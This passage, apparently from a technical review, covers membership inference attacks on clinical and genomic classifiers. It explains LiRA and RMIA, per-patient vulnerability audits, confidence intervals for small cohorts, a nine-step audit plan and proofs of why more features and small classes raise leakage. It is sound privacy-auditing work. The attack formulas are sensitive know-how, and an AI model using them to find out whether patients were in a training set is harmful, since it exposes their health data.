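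4. Query the target model, convert its confidence to φ and calculate

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of the normal curve. The higher Λ is, the stronger the evidence of membership. If the two fitted curves are correct, no other test based on φ detects more members at the same FPR.

Suppose the target model is 90% confident about both patient A and patient B, so φ is 2.2 for each. These values are invented:

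| | μ_in | σ_in | μ_out | σ_out | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, unusual | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.6 |
| Patient B, typical | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The same confidence is evidence that A is a member and weak evidence that B is not, whereas a loss threshold would classify both patients the same way. Even A's result is far from proof. If one in 100 people the attacker might test is a member, a ratio of 12.6 raises the probability of membership from 1% to only 11%.

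Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks using 256 reference models:

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Classifier trained on reference-model outputs | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

Part of LiRA's success on CIFAR-10 came from querying the model with shifted and mirrored copies of each image. With one query per image, LiRA's TPR was 5.6%. Gene measurements have no mirrored copies, so the single-query figure better indicates how much LiRA gains over the other attacks on genomic classifiers.

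LiRA worked equally well when the reference models' training data had no overlap with the target's, but it detected fewer members when that data came from a different source. For a rare disease, a second cohort from the same population may not exist, so an audit by the data's owner can overestimate how well an outsider could detect members. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer than 64 reference models, it was better to estimate one standard deviation across all records than a separate one for each.

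Outsiders also have difficulty setting the threshold. Jebreel and colleagues set it using only reference models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, and assumed that one record in 100 was a member. For ordinary CIFAR-10 models, an average of 95% of the records LiRA flagged were members. This fell to 67% with stronger regularisation, and to 49% when the developers also started from a network already trained on other images.

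The flagged records also changed from run to run. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 of them in every run. The ranking of records by vulnerability was steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. An auditor can therefore rely more on a broad group of high-ranking patients than on the exact list of those above a strict threshold.

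### RMIA

The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) reduces the number of reference models by using more people for comparison. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, compare the record x with many other records z from the same population:

LR(x, z) = [p_target(x) / p_ref(x)] / [p_target(z) / p_ref(z)].

p_target is the target model's confidence in the true label, and p_ref is the reference models' average confidence in that label. The score for x is the share of comparison records for which LR is at least γ, where γ is at least 1. If the target model is 90% confident in a patient's true label and the reference models average 60%, the patient's ratio of p_target to p_ref is 1.5. If 240 of 250 comparison patients have lower ratios, the score with γ = 1 is 0.96.

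The offline version of RMIA takes less computation and uses only reference models that were not trained on x. Training on a record usually raises a model's confidence in it, so the attacker adjusts p_ref upwards to compensate. With one reference model on CIFAR-10, offline RMIA had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA.

It is less clear which attack is stronger with hundreds of reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that RMIA detected 3.2% of CIFAR-10 members without any false positives, compared with 2.0% for LiRA. Jebreel and colleagues cite another comparison in which LiRA found a substantially larger number of vulnerable records than RMIA at an FPR of 0.1%. Small genomic models are quick to train, so an auditor can run both attacks. RMIA matters more for estimating what an outsider with few resources could do.

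RMIA still needs comparison patients, and a small cohort may not have enough. In a test with 254 reference models, its AUC fell from 0.69 with 25,000 comparison records to 0.65 with 250 and 0.59 with 25. With 25, the score also changes in steps of 0.04, which makes it hard to set a low FPR.

### Measuring each patient separately

Audits usually take one target model and test how well an attack separates its members from its non-members. Knolle and colleagues instead took one record at a time and tested how well its outputs separate models trained with it from models trained without it. They did this for seven clinical datasets:

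| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Type of skin lesion |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Eye disease and its stage |
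| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given patient and 100 had not. They fitted LiRA's two normal distributions to each record and calculated

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

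where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives 0.98 for the invented patient A and 0.61 for patient B. The same distributions also give the TPR at a chosen FPR. At an FPR of 1%, it is Φ((μ_in − μ_out − 2.33σ_out)/σ_in), or 61% for A and 3% for B. An AUC close to 1 can therefore still leave many members undetected at a low FPR.

A patient's score was the highest AUC among that patient's records, since identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient took part. Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." Every dataset had a small group of highly vulnerable patients, but they barely affected the attack's overall success, which was close to chance. If 1% of patients had an AUC of 0.99 and the rest had 0.50, the average would be only 0.505.

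Larger models exposed more patients. For the skin images, the share with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest network, 1 in 10,000 (only one or two images) for a larger network of the same type, 1 in 1,000 for a vision transformer, and 1 in 10 for the same kind of transformer given images with four times as many pixels. This last increase was the largest, so the number of input features may have contributed as well as model capacity. Diagnostic performance also improved greatly across this series, which would have given a developer a reason to choose the model that exposed the most patients.

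Exposure can also increase without any improvement in diagnosis. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used the same audit method on small classifiers that took their inputs from a fixed X-ray network. One classifier's overall attack AUC rose from 0.69 after five passes through the training data to 0.91 after 30, while its diagnostic performance stayed the same. After 30 passes, 59% of patients had a score of at least 0.9. An audit must therefore copy the length of training as well as the type of model.

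Knolle and colleagues also examined the 1% of records with the highest AUCs. In the emergency data, this group contained 31% more records from Black patients than their share of the dataset would predict, 18% more from patients with cancer and 126% more from patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Among the mammograms, findings suspicious for cancer appeared about 13 times as often as expected, even though the models had learned only to predict breast density. Extremely dense breasts appeared almost nine times as often. Most of the large excesses were in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset, but the correlation between excess and group size was only weak to moderate. Askari and Golnari found that how strongly the X-ray network's output reflected a patient's age, sex or race predicted almost none of that patient's vulnerability. Unusual medical findings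 predicted more of it.

An attack can succeed with only part of a record. When Knolle and colleagues kept only 20 features, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, attack AUCs were still high for some emergency patients. They also attacked two public chest X-ray models using RMIA with a single public reference model, and reached overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, which may explain part of the attack's success.

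None of the seven datasets was genomic. Even the smallest had about 80 times as many records as a cohort of 200 patients, and the emergency records had just 64 features each. The results therefore give no estimate of how many patients a gene-expression classifier would expose.

### What a small cohort does to the measurement

With 100 non-members, an auditor cannot observe an FPR between 0 and 1%. If none of them is a false positive, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 0 to 3.6%. Suppose the attack also detects 10 of 100 members, and someone uses it to screen 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. It would correctly flag about 100 people but could wrongly flag anywhere from 0 to about 3,600. Showing that the FPR is below 1% takes at least 368 non-members with no false positives among them, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes at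 least 3,688.

Training more models does not solve this problem. Testing 100 non-members on each of 200 models yields 20,000 scores, but these still come from at most a few hundred people. More models do improve the estimate for each person. With 100 models trained on a patient's record and 100 trained without it, the standard error of that patient's AUC is about 0.04 when the true value is 0.5 and about 0.02 when it is 0.95. In a cohort of 200, the highest AUC would be about 0.61 by chance alone, so a value of 0.6 is no evidence of exposure, while 0.95 is strong evidence.

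Training on random halves also changes what the auditor measures. It halves S, the number of patients with a given label, so a subtype with 20 patients has only ten in each audit model's training data. Smaller classes usually make a model depend more on each patient, and when they do, the audit will overstate the exposure from the released model. Halving the data can also make an exact fit possible. For example, a least-squares fit on 978 genes cannot in general reproduce the labels of all 1,089 TCGA breast cancer patients exactly, but it can for half of them.

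Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* by defining separate membership games. In one, the record stays fixed while the other training records vary, which is what an audit with random halves measures. In another, the model stays fixed, which matches an attack on a particular released classifier. In a third, both the record and the rest of the dataset stay fixed, so only the randomness of training can hide whether the record was used. Without that randomness, training produces one output with the patient's record and one without it, and any difference between them, however small, gives an AUC of 1. The attacker in this game already knows every other record in the cohort, which is a much stronger assumption than most attacks require.

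As in the membership game, an attack may succeed by detecting which hospital or laboratory the samples came from. Similarly, when Zarifzadeh and colleagues took the non-members from a different image collection, the loss threshold had a high AUC because the model was less confident about unfamiliar kinds of image. Splitting one cohort at random into members and non-members avoids the problem. When a split is impossible, the auditor can run the same attack on a model trained on neither group. If the attack still separates the groups, something other than membership is responsible.

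Relatives and repeated samples also distort results. A non-member may resemble a sibling in the training set closely enough to cause a false positive. If the model can learn much the same from a patient's sibling, removing the patient changes the model less, so the patient's score falls. Repeated samples from one patient lower the score in the same way. Knolle and colleagues first split their data by record, found that this underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records, and then split by patient instead.

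Taking the highest AUC among a patient's records errs in the opposite direction, because a patient with more records has more chances of a high value. In most of Askari and Golnari's models, the number of records explained 19–33% of the variation in patients' scores when the score was the maximum, but no more than 4% when it was the average or the AUC of one random record. When they assigned membership at random, 1% of patients still scored above about 0.61. The maximum is still relevant to an attacker who has all of a patient's records, but an auditor needs to compare it with the maximum expected by chance for the same number of records.

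### An audit plan for 200 patients

Suppose a hospital plans to release a classifier trained on 200 patients with 20,000 gene readings each. The patients fall into three subtypes of 120, 60 and 20, and training takes ten seconds. Programming an audit for memorisation need not be a major obstacle. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a written specification that included a reference-model attack on clinical classifiers. Two of the three models tested completed all 18 of their runs, at a total cost of $8 for one and $12 for the other.

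1. **Define the release.** Record whether users will see categories, confidences or the model file, and audit the same outputs. LiRA and RMIA need confidences. If users will see only categories, use the memorisation score based on correct answers.

2. **Group related samples.** Keep all samples from one patient together in every split. Do the same for close relatives, and note that the result then describes the exposure of a family, not of one person. Spread hospitals and laboratory batches evenly.

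3. **Train on halves.** Split the cohort at random into two groups of 100 patients, keeping the subtypes in proportion, and train a model on each group. Repeat this 100 times. Every patient is then in the training set of exactly 100 of the 200 models. Repeat gene selection and every other step that learns from the data within each training group, and train for as long as the released model will.

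4. **Score every patient.** Calculate φ for each patient and model, then the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Check the normal curves against the actual scores. With 100 models trained without the patient, any FPR below 1% depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

5. **Find the chance level.** For each of the 100 splits, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' membership lists, then recalculate every AUC. Repeat this 1,000 times and note the highest AUC each time. A patient whose real AUC exceeds 95% of these maxima is unlikely to owe it to chance.

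6. **Approach the full cohort size.** Divide the patients into ten groups of 20 and train ten models, leaving out a different group each time. After 100 random divisions, there are 1,000 models, and every patient is missing from exactly 100 of them. The smallest subtype now has about 18 patients per model instead of ten. If the AUCs are lower than in step 3, the halves probably overstated the risk. Steps 3 and 6 together take about three hours and 20 minutes of computing.

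7. **Imitate an outsider.** Treat each half-trained model as the target, set the attack's threshold using other models, and count the true and false positives. Then repeat the attack with RMIA and a single reference model. Do not quote an FPR below 1% for the released model, which will have trained on all 200 patients, unless at least 368 comparable outsiders are available to test it.

8. **Repeat with new random splits.** Report the patients who rank high both times, since a list from one run may change in the next.

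9. **Report counts and intervals for each subtype.** If four of the 20 patients in the smallest subtype have an AUC of at least 0.95, the 95% interval for similar patients runs from 6% to 44%. If none of the 200 patients reaches 0.95, the upper limit is still 1.8%, so a cohort of this size could easily miss an exposure that affects one patient in 1,000.

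## Proofs that more features make training records easier to detect

A model that fits its training patients exactly gives them outputs that differ from those of new patients. The less the two groups' outputs overlap, the more often an attacker can tell the groups apart. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) calculated this overlap for linear regression and proved that once there are enough features per training record, adding more raises the membership advantage of the best possible attack.

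### An attacker who does not know the outcome

The data model in the proof has D features, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A person's outcome is a number, such as a hormone level, equal to a weighted sum of all D features plus noise with variance σ². The true weights are random with variance 1/D each, so the features together contribute a variance of about 1, and no feature is expected to matter more than another. The researcher uses only p of the D features and computes the minimum-norm fit to n records, with p greater than n + 1.

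The attacker has a person's features and the model's output for that person, and knows n, the training method and the population. The attacker does not know the person's outcome. Tan and colleagues consider this realistic because people often use a model when nobody has measured the outcome. For instance, someone who has a stranger's genotype may not know how that stranger responded to a drug.

If the whole process were repeated with new training data each time, the outputs for a fixed person would centre on 0 whether or not that person was in the training set, but their variance would differ between the two cases.

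If the person is a member, the model returns their recorded outcome, noise included. The output therefore varies as much as the outcome itself:

σ₁² = σ² + ‖x‖²/D,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the person's squared features. This is close to σ² + 1 and does not depend on p.

If the person is not a member, the variance is

σ₀² = (n/p) × [1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D)/(p − n − 1)] × ‖xₚ‖²,

where ‖xₚ‖² covers only the p features in use and is close to p. Multiplied out, the first term is about n/D. It is small because n records determine the weights in only n directions, so the model recovers only a fraction n/D of the signal. The second term is the noise that the model absorbed from the training outcomes, including the effect of the features it leaves out. This term shrinks as p grows because the minimum-norm fit spreads the same noise over more features.

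The best test compares the heights of the two normal curves at the observed output. When σ₁ is larger than σ₀, it classifies the person as a member if the output is further from 0 than α, the point where the curves cross:

α² = σ₀²σ₁² ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) / (σ₁² − σ₀²).

Its membership advantage is 2[Φ(α/σ₀) − Φ(α/σ₁)], averaged over people. With 400 records, 20,000 available features and a noise variance of 1, members' outputs have a variance of 2, and the formulas give:

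| Features used (p) | Variance for non-members | Output that indicates a member | TPR | FPR | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.00 | Within 1.92 of 0 | 82.6% | 50.3% | 0.32 |
| 800 | 1.98 | Beyond 1.41 | 31.8% | 31.6% | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | Beyond 0.96 | 49.8% | 17.3% | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | Beyond 0.40 | 77.7% | 4.6% | 0.73 |

As p increases from just above n, the attacker's advantage first falls and then rises. When p is only slightly above n, the weights are so large that non-members' outputs vary more than members' outputs, so the attacker labels records with outputs near 0 as members. The two variances are equal at about p = 2n, where this attacker can do no better than guess. Beyond that point, the advantage grows with p.

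As p and D become much larger than n, σ₀² approaches 0 and the advantage approaches 1. The advantage rises slowly because members whose outcomes are near 0 still look like non-members. When the model uses every feature and the noise variance is 1, the advantage is 0.60 at 18 features per record, which is the ratio in the TCGA breast cancer cohort. It is 0.90 at 500 features per record, which is the ratio for 40 patients and 20,000 genes.

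The formulas are exact only for very large datasets, but Tan and colleagues found that they closely matched a simulation with 100 records and 3,000 features. For each of 20 people, Tan and colleagues estimated the output distributions from 100,000 samples.

### Leakage from a model that has learned little

In the example with 400 records, the model predicts badly at every p above n + 1. Its expected squared error on new people is 3.94 with 800 features, 2.46 with 2,000 and 2.0004 with 20,000, while predicting 0 for everyone would give an error of 2. With 20,000 features, non-members' outputs cluster near 0 because 400 records contain little information about that many equally important weights.

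The limit of 1 therefore does not apply to every accurate model that fits its training data exactly. If such a model predicted new people as well as the noise allows, its outputs would have a variance of about 1 for non-members, compared with 2 for members, and the attacker's advantage would be only 0.17.

Tan and colleagues also simulated three less simple settings:

- **Hidden factors:** 20 hidden factors determined the outcomes of 200 records, and the model saw many noisy readings of those factors.
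- **Time series:** the model reconstructed a signal from 128 of its 1,024 time points. The attacker tried to find out which points it had used, much as someone might try to learn when a patient had visited a hospital.
- **Random nonlinear features:** the model received random nonlinear transformations of 5,000 inputs for 100 records.

In each setting, the advantage increased with the number of features once the model was sufficiently overparameterised. The hidden-factor simulation is the most relevant to gene expression.

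### An attacker who knows the outcome

If a model fits its training data exactly, an attacker who knows a person's outcome can tell whether that person was in the training data just by checking whether the model's output equals the outcome. The two always match for members, while a continuous output has essentially no chance of matching for non-members. The attacker's advantage is therefore 1 even with 800 features, where an attacker who doesn't know the outcome has an advantage of 0.

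Rounding would barely help, because even if the service and the attacker both rounded to one decimal place, only about 3% of non-members in the 20,000-feature example would match by chance. Reporting categories instead of numbers would prevent this particular attack, because the model also puts many non-members in the correct category.

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) separates the same two kinds of evidence in a related regression model by splitting LiRA's likelihood ratio into a term for the ratio of the variances and a term for the model's error on the record. When the variances are similar, the error provides most of the evidence. An attacker who does not know the record's outcome cannot calculate that error.

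### Ridge penalties, noise and fewer features

Tan and colleagues found that when p is much larger than n, a stronger ridge penalty raises the advantage of an attacker without the outcome, although the penalty prevents an exact fit and so might be expected to protect members. The penalty shrinks non-members' outputs by a larger factor than members' outputs, and an attacker who knows the penalty can adjust the threshold to match.

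The penalty has a large effect only when the number of features per record, p/n, is modest. If the model uses a small part of the available features and has no penalty, the variance of its outputs for members is about p/n − 1 times that for non-members. This ratio rises towards p/n + 1 as the penalty grows. At two features per record it rises from 1 to 3, while at 50 it rises only from 49 to 51.

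Using fewer features reduces the advantage but also makes the model less accurate. Tan and colleagues compared this with adding noise to the outputs of a model that uses every feature, and found essentially the same trade-off. In the 400-record example, cutting the model from 20,000 features to 2,000 lowers the advantage from 0.73 to 0.32 and raises the squared error by 0.455. Adding noise with a variance of 0.455 to the full model's outputs has the same two effects.

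However, their calculation adds noise only to non-members' outputs, which a real service could do only if it recognised its own training patients. Adding noise to everyone's outputs would require a variance of about 0.60 to bring the advantage down to 0.32. Cutting features would then be the less damaging option, at least when all features are equally informative and the researcher drops them without looking at the outcomes.

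### How far training pulls a classifier's output

In their 2023 paper on regularisation, Tan and colleagues turned to classification, studying logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The sigmoid function converts the model's output z into a predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The attacker sees the output and knows the label y, which is 0 or 1.

Let z_out be the output a patient would have received from a model trained without them. Including the patient changes the output to the value of z that minimises

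γ × loss(z) + ½(z − z_out)².

This is called a proximal step. It balances a lower loss on the patient's label against staying close to z_out. Setting the derivative to zero gives

z + γ(sigmoid(z) − y) = z_out.

The number γ sets how strongly a record pulls its own output towards its label. It depends on n, p, the penalty and the spread of the features, but in the limit of large datasets it is the same for every record. For a patient with label 1 and γ = 5:

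| Output if left out | Probability if left out | Output after training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 3.20 | 96% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.18 | 76% |
| −3 | 5% | −0.22 | 44% |

In the middle row, the sigmoid of 1.18 is about 0.765, so 1.18 + 5 × (0.765 − 1) is approximately 0, which satisfies the equation. The shift always equals γ times the error that remains after training. Training therefore barely changes the output for the patient in the first row, whom the model would have classified confidently anyway. It changes the output for the patient in the last row much more, although the model still misclassifies that patient.

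If the penalty stays fixed while p/n grows, γ grows at least in proportion to p/n, and the outputs for new patients shrink towards 0. Tan and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage then approaches 1, even if the attacker uses one loss threshold for everyone. Both papers' results show that a fixed ridge penalty cannot protect members when the number of features per record grows without limit.

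### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The 2022 paper found that stronger regularisation can increase leakage. The 2023 paper found that a large, well-regularised model can be more private and more accurate than a small one.

Part of the difference comes from what the attacker knows. This can be seen within the 2022 data model by letting the ridge penalty grow very large and calculating the advantage with and without knowledge of the outcome. With 400 records, 20,000 available features and a noise variance of 1, the results are:

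| Features used | Outcome unknown, no penalty | Outcome unknown, very strong penalty | Outcome known, no penalty | Outcome known, very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.82 |

The same penalty makes detection easier for an attacker who doesn't know the outcome and harder for one who does. The attacker who knows the outcome still does better in every row. These figures apply if the service reports outputs precisely enough for an attacker to undo the shrinkage.

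The data models also differ. In the 2022 model, every feature carries the same small amount of signal. The 2023 paper uses d strong features that determine the label and a long tail of weak features unrelated to it. Overfitting can be benign in this setting, and adding more weak features can improve accuracy.

Finally, the papers make different comparisons. The 2022 result describes how leakage changes as the penalty increases while the number of features stays fixed. The 2023 paper varies the penalty for models of several sizes and compares them at the same accuracy or the same leakage. At low enough error rates, the larger models had the better trade-off between accuracy and leakage. But when the researchers chose the penalty only to minimise test error, the larger models were more accurate and leaked more. A developer who tunes a classifier for accuracy alone should therefore expect the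 same pattern.

Even a very strong penalty does not remove all leakage. In the 2023 data model, as the penalty grows, the classifier comes to depend only on the difference between the two classes' average profiles, and each patient is part of one of those averages. The best attack still has an advantage of about 0.35 when there are five records per strong feature, a long tail of weak features, and equal total variance in the strong and weak groups.

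### Tests on neural networks

Tan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks, using early stopping as the regulariser. They varied the width of the networks, which changes the number of parameters, and trained them on three tasks:

| Task | Records used to train each model | Reference models | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify shoppers by 600 yes/no purchase features | 10,000 | 50 | 3,000 passes |
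| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs | 25,000 | 50 | About 256 passes |
| Translate English sentences into German | 14,500 | 15 | 300 passes |

When the researchers stopped training at the best validation accuracy, wider networks generally had lower test error and a higher membership advantage. Wider networks had lower error when all networks were stopped at the same level of leakage, and leaked less when all were stopped at the same error. Wider networks seem to learn the general pattern even faster than they memorise individual records, so stopping early keeps most of the accuracy.

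Longer training could increase leakage without improving accuracy, as in Askari and Golnari's tests. Wider networks also had the advantage when Tan and colleagues measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and when they trained CIFAR-10 networks with differential privacy at ε from 1 to 100.

They also trained support vector machines, mostly on 100 records with up to 1,000 features. In the overparameterised range, where they used essentially no regularisation, the advantage increased with the number of features. These tests are closer to genomic data in shape than the neural network experiments, which all used thousands of training records.

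Making a gene classifier's network wider is a different decision from measuring more genes. The experiments varied the width of the network but kept the shoppers' records at 600 features. They therefore support trying larger, well-regularised networks on the same inputs, but they do not show that adding thousands of genes would be harmless. Tan and colleagues do not claim that wider networks always help, and they do not recommend relying on early stopping alone as a defence.

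### Newer results

Having fewer features than records does not prevent leakage. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, studied ordinary least squares with n greater than p. For each record, the squared error after training equals

(1 − h)² × the squared error if left out,

where h is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much its own outcome influences its fitted value. The leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. For a least-squares fit on 978 genes from 1,089 patients, the average is 0.90, and a patient with this leverage would have a training error about 1% as large as their left-out error. An attacker who knows the outcomes could therefore still detect many of the model's members.

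The 2022 theory averages over training records, while Dorseuil and colleagues fix one record and treat the others as random. They found that when n is much larger than p, the expected gap between left-out and training error is approximately

2ε²h̄/(n − p).

Here ε is the person's deviation from the true relationship between features and outcome, and h̄ measures how unusual the person's features are in the population. The most exposed people therefore have both unusual features and outcomes that the true relationship predicts badly.

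This led them to a score that needs only one trained model. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of records with the highest scores included 63% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA, compared with 54% when they ranked records by training loss. Calculating the scores was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training 200 reference models. The score is less suitable for very wide genomic models, because it increasingly underestimates the change in loss as leverage approaches 1. On a dataset of 768 records, the most vulnerable 1% was about seven records, and the results varied widely between models.

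Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) show in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* that any sufficiently accurate release of feature averages leaks some information, however the publisher adds noise. Their attacker knows the true population averages. For each feature, the attacker multiplies the error in the published average by the person's deviation from the population average, then adds up the products.

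Suppose a hospital publishes the averages of 20,000 independent, standardised genes for 200 patients, adding enough noise to bring the typical error to 0.2 standard deviations. Non-members' scores centre on 0 with a standard deviation of about 28, while members' scores average about 20,000/200 = 100. The hospital cannot choose noise that reliably cancels this difference, because it does not know the true population averages.

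More generally, if p is greater than n and the typical error is well below √p/n, the attack identifies at least one member with high probability at an FPR of no more than 1/(2n). For 200 patients and 20,000 genes, √p/n is 0.71. Gaucher and colleagues also prove a version for independent yes-or-no features. They describe how other researchers extended the result to linear regression, models such as logistic regression, and the selection of relevant features, which means that choosing a gene panel can also reveal membership.

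*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) analyses models that apply many random transformations to their inputs and then fit a linear model. It proves that the accuracy lost to differential privacy can become negligible even when the model has far more parameters than records. This requires many more records than original inputs. About as many records as inputs are enough for accuracy, and the additional records make the loss from privacy negligible. A classifier with 20,000 gene inputs would therefore need far more than 20,000 patients. *Differentially Private Random Feature Model* (Liao, Needell and colleagues, 2024) makes a minimum-norm model of the same kind differentially private by adding noise after training, and proves a bound on its error.

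### From Gaussian features to genes

When an attacker does not know the outcome, the number of genes alone is a poor guide to the attacker's advantage, because correlation between genes changes it considerably. For 40 patients whose outcomes are purely random and normally distributed, the advantage is 0.90 with 20,000 independent features. It falls to 0.32 if the features form 200 groups, with perfect correlation within each group, and to roughly 0.6 if two strong hidden factors account for half the variance and gene-specific noise accounts for the rest.

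The 2023 data model is more realistic than the 2022 one because it separates a few strong patterns from many weak ones. It still assumes that the features are Gaussian, which expression counts and genotypes are not. It also assumes that the weak patterns are unrelated to the label, but a gene that varies little may matter for a disease. Gaucher and colleagues' results for independent yes-or-no features do not fully describe genotypes either, because neighbouring variants are often inherited together.

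The calculations also assume that the attacker knows the exact distribution of outputs for members and non-members, which a real attacker can only estimate. One result requires neither this knowledge nor Gaussian features. If a model reproduces continuous training outcomes exactly and reports them precisely, anyone who knows a person's features and outcome can check whether the model's output matches that outcome, however strongly the genes are correlated.

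## Why small classes are memorised most

The fewer patients share a label, the more a model tends to depend on each of them. This effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier that stores only the average profile of each class, called the class centroid, and assigns a new patient to the class with the most similar centroid. More complex classifiers, such as logistic regression with a very strong ridge penalty, can behave similarly.

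### One patient's share of a centroid

Let m be the average profile of everyone in the population with a given label. The centroid is an average over only S training patients, so it differs from m a little in every gene. An attacker can test whether a particular patient is one of the S using the method of Gaucher and colleagues, which multiplies the patient's difference from m in each gene by the centroid's difference from m and adds up the products.

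Assume for now that the p genes are independent and have a variance of 1 within the class. If the patient is not in the training set, any resemblance to the centroid is due to chance, and the sum centres on 0 with a standard deviation of about √(p/S). If the patient is in the training set, their own profile makes up 1/S of the centroid. This adds the sum of their squared differences divided by S, or about p/S. The sums for members and non-members therefore differ by

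(p/S) / √(p/S) = √(p/S) standard deviations.

The shift in any one gene is far too small to notice, but the shifts all push the sum in the same direction. Their total therefore grows in proportion to p, while the chance similarities partly cancel and their total grows only as √p. If the genes are correlated, the effective number of features within the class replaces p. The true positive rate at an FPR of 1% is then Φ(√(effective features / S) − 2.33).

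In the TCGA breast cancer cohort, each of the 40 normal-like patients makes up 2.5% of their class centroid, and each of the 562 luminal A patients 0.18%. The TPR depends heavily on the effective number of features, which is an assumption here:

| Effective features | TPR at 1% FPR, S = 40 | TPR at 1% FPR, S = 562 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2% |
| 200 | 46% | 4% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 33% |

These figures are for typical patients. With 200 effective features, a luminal A patient who differs from the class average by twice the usual amount on every feature has a TPR of 13% instead of 4%. Exposure therefore depends only partly on class size, as Knolle and colleagues also found in clinical data.

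The attacker also has to know m, which is harder for a rare subtype. If the attacker estimates m from 40 other normal-like patients, the errors in that estimate roughly double the variance, and the TPR falls from 46% to about 23%. An attacker who has the centroid itself and knows exactly how the genes vary together can do better by giving less weight to the directions in which patients differ most. The difference between members and non-members then returns to √(p/S), even for correlated genes. With 978 genes, this would raise the TPR for luminal A from 4% to 16%. However, the attacker would need a good estimate of the correlations between all 978 genes, which is difficult to get without data from many more than 978 people.

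### Tracing people in pooled DNA

Geneticists developed this kind of test for forensic samples that contain DNA from many people. The measured frequency of each genetic variant in such a mixture is an average over the contributors. An investigator can check whether a person's genotype at each variant is closer to the mixture than to a reference population, and add up the results. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, worked out the theory behind the test, explored its limits in simulations and then tried it on real DNA. They identified individuals in complex mixtures, including some who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

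The centroid calculation shows why such a small share can be enough. Suppose 1,000 people contribute equally to a pool, and a laboratory measures 100,000 independent variants without error. Contributors and non-contributors then differ by √(100,000/1,000) = 10 standard deviations. In practice, measurements have errors and neighbouring variants are correlated, so the difference would be smaller.

Publishing a centroid classifier reveals its class averages, so the same reasoning applies to it. Gaucher and colleagues later proved that adding noise does not prevent tracing if the averages remain accurate enough. In the example of the hospital that publishes noisy gene averages for 200 patients, the noise reduces the difference between members and non-members from 10 standard deviations to about 3.5, which still gives a true positive rate of 89% at a false positive rate of 1%.

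### The square-root law

*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) uses a centroid classifier as a simplified model of fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a network already trained on other data. In this model, the records in each class are normally distributed around a true average. The trainer draws 2S records per class, picks S at random and averages them to get the centroid. The classifier's score for a record x is the inner product of x and the centroid. The attacker sees only this score, but can train any number of reference models. Because the scores are normally distributed, LiRA is the best possible attack.

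Including the record raises its average score by x·(x − m)/S. The standard deviation of the score is √(xᵀCx/S), where C is the covariance matrix within the class. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

r = |x·(x − m)| / √(S × xᵀCx),

and the true positive rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + r). When r is small, TPR − FPR is approximately r times the height of the standard normal curve at Φ⁻¹(FPR). As r is proportional to S^(−1/2), so is TPR − FPR, and quadrupling the number of records per class halves it. Tobaben and colleagues proved this for each record as well as for the average, and derived an upper bound of the same form for RMIA.

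For small classes, where r is not small, TPR − FPR declines faster than under the square-root law. In the example with 200 effective features, increasing S from 40 to 562 divides TPR − FPR by about 14, while the square-root law would divide it by less than 4. Each additional patient therefore reduces exposure most in the classes with the fewest patients.

### Tests on images

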